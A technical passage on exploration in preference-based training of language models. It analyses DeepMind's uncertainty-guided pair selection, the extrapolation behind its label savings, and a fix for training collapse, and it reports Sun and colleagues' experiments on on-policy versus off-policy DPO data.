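The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that DeepMind had fine-tuned on demonstrations. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human labeller. For each pair of answers, the simulator converted the reward model's two scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and used it to draw the choice at random, so the labels were noisy. Training used up to 200,000 prompts on subjects including writing, coding and mathematics, with one comparison per prompt. On another 1,000 prompts, the simulator estimated how often the labeller would choose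 the trained model's answer over the starting model's.

The study compared four methods:

- **Offline training** collects every comparison from the starting model, fits the reward model once and then trains the policy against it.
- **Periodic training** collects 400 batches of 64 comparisons, retrains both models from their starting points on all the data so far, and uses the new policy for the next 400 batches.
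- **Online training** updates both models after every batch of 64. It draws 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy and sends two of them, chosen at random, to the labeller.
- **Information-directed exploration** does the same, except that it chooses the two responses by uncertainty.

To measure uncertainty, the last method adds 200 small networks to the reward model, increasing its parameter count by less than 5%. The networks form an ensemble of 100 members, each combining a fixed random network with one that learns from the labels. The random networks keep the members' predictions different where labels are scarce. For each of the 120 pairs among the 16 responses, every member predicts the probability that the first response wins. The method sends the labeller the pair whose predictions have the largest variance across members.

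If $g_z$ is the reward gap that member $z$ predicts and $p$ is the typical predicted probability, this variance is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}_z\big[\sigma(g_z)\big]\approx\big[p(1-p)\big]^2\,\mathrm{Var}_z[g_z].$$

The rule therefore favors pairs whose gap the members disagree about, but gives lower priority to pairs with a nearly certain winner. If the members' gaps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, typical predictions range from 27% to 73%. If they average 5 with the same standard deviation, typical predictions range only from 98.2% to 99.8%, so the rule will probably select another pair.

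In one example, the prompt asks for the sentiment of a comment about water in food. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing two samples at random will often produce pairs like the first, which waste a label on a difference in wording.

### What produced the tenfold saving

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline training on 200,000. This gain of more than ten times is measured against the weakest of the other three methods, so it combines the effect of continually updating the models with the effect of choosing which pairs to label.

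Comparing online training with information-directed exploration isolates the effect of pair selection fairly well, because both generate 16 responses per prompt and update the policy in the same way. Information-directed exploration also uses a more complex output layer for its main reward estimate, but DeepMind found that such a layer didn't improve the other algorithms. DeepMind attributes large gains to both online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration, and information-directed exploration has higher win rates in the study's curves, but DeepMind doesn't report how much each separately reduces the number of labels needed.

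The remaining comparison is between offline and online training, which differ in more than the timing of updates. Online training also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses, and draws 16 responses to each of 64 additional prompts for every batch. It therefore needs fewer human judgements but more computation, generating about 32 responses per label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels.

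Periodic training is a poor substitute for online training at this scale because its first update comes after 25,600 labels. At 20,000 labels, its data are still the same kind as in offline training. Developers commonly introduce a new policy every week or so, which would miss much of the benefit of continual updates if the total number of labels were small.

The study's other figure, a thousandfold gain, is an extrapolation. DeepMind fitted each method's win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

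$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ differ between methods. The fitted curves imply that exploration with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion, which is 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. Small changes in the exponents matter at that distance. Starting from the observed match between 20,000 and 200,000 labels, a thousandfold gain requires exploration's exponent $b$ to be about 2.2 times the offline one. If it were 1.8 times as large, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold.

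The simulated labeller also judged the final policies, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would prefer the results. Its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learner assumes, but human labels on unusual pairs may not. Inconsistent labels can also inflate an ensemble's estimate of how much it still has to learn.

All 16 candidates come from the current policy, and each token must be among the five most probable at its position, so the study explores only within the policy's range. As with best-versus-worst pairs, selection can make any given pair at most 120 times more likely. If a response still had a probability of one in a million on every prompt, it would appear about three times among the 3.2 million candidates for 200,000 labels. The study is therefore strong evidence for choosing pairs carefully, but it doesn't test whether an altered policy would have found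 better responses.

DeepMind also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a separate reward model. The best version improved on offline training but did not come close to online training with a reward model. This result is a reason for caution about the optimistic methods in earlier sections, most of which build on DPO.

### Collapse in long runs

In DeepMind's experiments, earlier online algorithms improved for some number of batches, and then their win rate fell sharply. Developers can return to a checkpoint from before the drop or delay it with a lower learning rate, but both remedies gave a worse final policy than the method DeepMind adopted.

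For each ordered pair $(y,y')$, the policy update moves $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ in proportion to

$$P_r(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon,$$

where $P_r$ is the reward model's predicted preference probability and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that the study calls an affirmative nudge. Training uses every pair in both orders. Without the nudge, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets a push of $+0.2$ and its opponent one of $-0.2$. With a nudge of 0.01, chosen here for illustration, the pushes become $+0.21$ and $-0.19$. This change let training continue without a collapse and without a lower learning rate.

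The study doesn't explain in detail why such a small term matters. For independent samples from the exact policy, its average effect would be zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=0.$$

But the sampled responses contain only tokens from the top five, and some updates use only the highest- and lowest-scoring samples. A plausible explanation is that lowering the probability of losing responses moves probability to tokens that are never sampled, so no label can correct the shift. The nudge would move some of that probability back.

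Part of DeepMind's update works in the opposite direction from XPO's bonus, which lowers the log-probability of responses in the data to make room for others. DeepMind's policy stays closer to what it has sampled, and exploration comes from the choice of which pair of responses to compare. The update also penalizes moving away from a running average of recent policies, whereas the usual objective penalizes distance from the fixed starting model. The ratio limit that greedy sampling's guarantee depends on therefore doesn't apply to the run as a whole.

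### When other models' responses work better

Deliberate exploration means trying to produce responses that the current policy rarely gives. Developers can also take such responses from other models. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested when using responses from other models works better than sampling from the current policy.

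Five language models were trained with DPO for two rounds. In each round, the pairs came either from the model itself (on-policy) or from UltraFeedback, whose responses other models had written (off-policy). The ranking model PairRM labelled both kinds, so the labeller's preferences were the same for both. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, first for off-policy pairs and then for on-policy pairs.

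| Model and starting win rate | First round | Second round, after off-policy pairs | Second round, after on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 24.59% | 27.73 / **34.04** | 27.83 / **40.57** | 36.36 / **44.52** |
| Zephyr-7B, 8.12% | **20.77** / 13.70 | 23.77 / **33.28** | **22.22** / 19.16 |
| Phi-2, 5.81% | **5.97** / 4.21 | **6.44** / 4.92 | **5.73** / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 5.41% | **7.24** / 4.85 | **9.27** / 7.65 | **7.08** / 5.75 |
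| Pythia-6.9B, 1.81% | **1.28** / 1.02 | **2.51** / 2.01 | **2.79** / 2.21 |

Off-policy pairs did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, but most of those 11 differences were under 2.5 points and between weak models. The results were clearest for Llama, which always did better with its own responses, and Zephyr, which did better with off-policy pairs at first and with its own responses later. Zephyr initially gained 12.7 points from off-policy pairs and 5.6 from its own. After that round of off-policy training, its own responses became much more useful, and the combination reached 33.28%, compared with 19.16% for two rounds of on-policy pairs.

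Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely gives good responses and benefits from varied examples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits more from comparisons between good responses. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of the data's source, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write a third set of responses for Zephyr. These were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied.

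In the first round, training on the Llama responses brought Zephyr to 13.53%, almost the same as training on its own responses. After a round of off-policy training, the Llama responses brought it to 29.32%, well above the result from another round of UltraFeedback pairs but below the result from Zephyr's own responses. Being off-policy therefore doesn't by itself explain UltraFeedback's early advantage. Greater variety is a plausible reason, but the Llama set differed in both quality and variety, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

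Sun and colleagues choose between the two sources by comparing the model's responses with the off-policy ones four times per prompt. If the off-policy responses win more often, the model trains on those. This rule chose the better source in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of on-policy training, when its own responses won 58% of the comparisons but off-policy pairs still produced the better model.

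Results with SLiC-HF, another preference-training method, mostly followed the same pattern. In one run, however, Llama reached 28.88% after a round of off-policy pairs and then fell to 12.66% after a round of on-policy pairs.

Both responses in these off-policy pairs came from outside the model, whereas most exploration methods keep one response from the current policy. Developers could still run Sun and colleagues' test on a sample of an exploring policy's responses before paying for a full set of labels. But the test would reject an exploring policy, such as Xiong and colleagues' enhancer, if most of its responses were worse, even when comparing them with the current policy's would correct an important error in the reward model.
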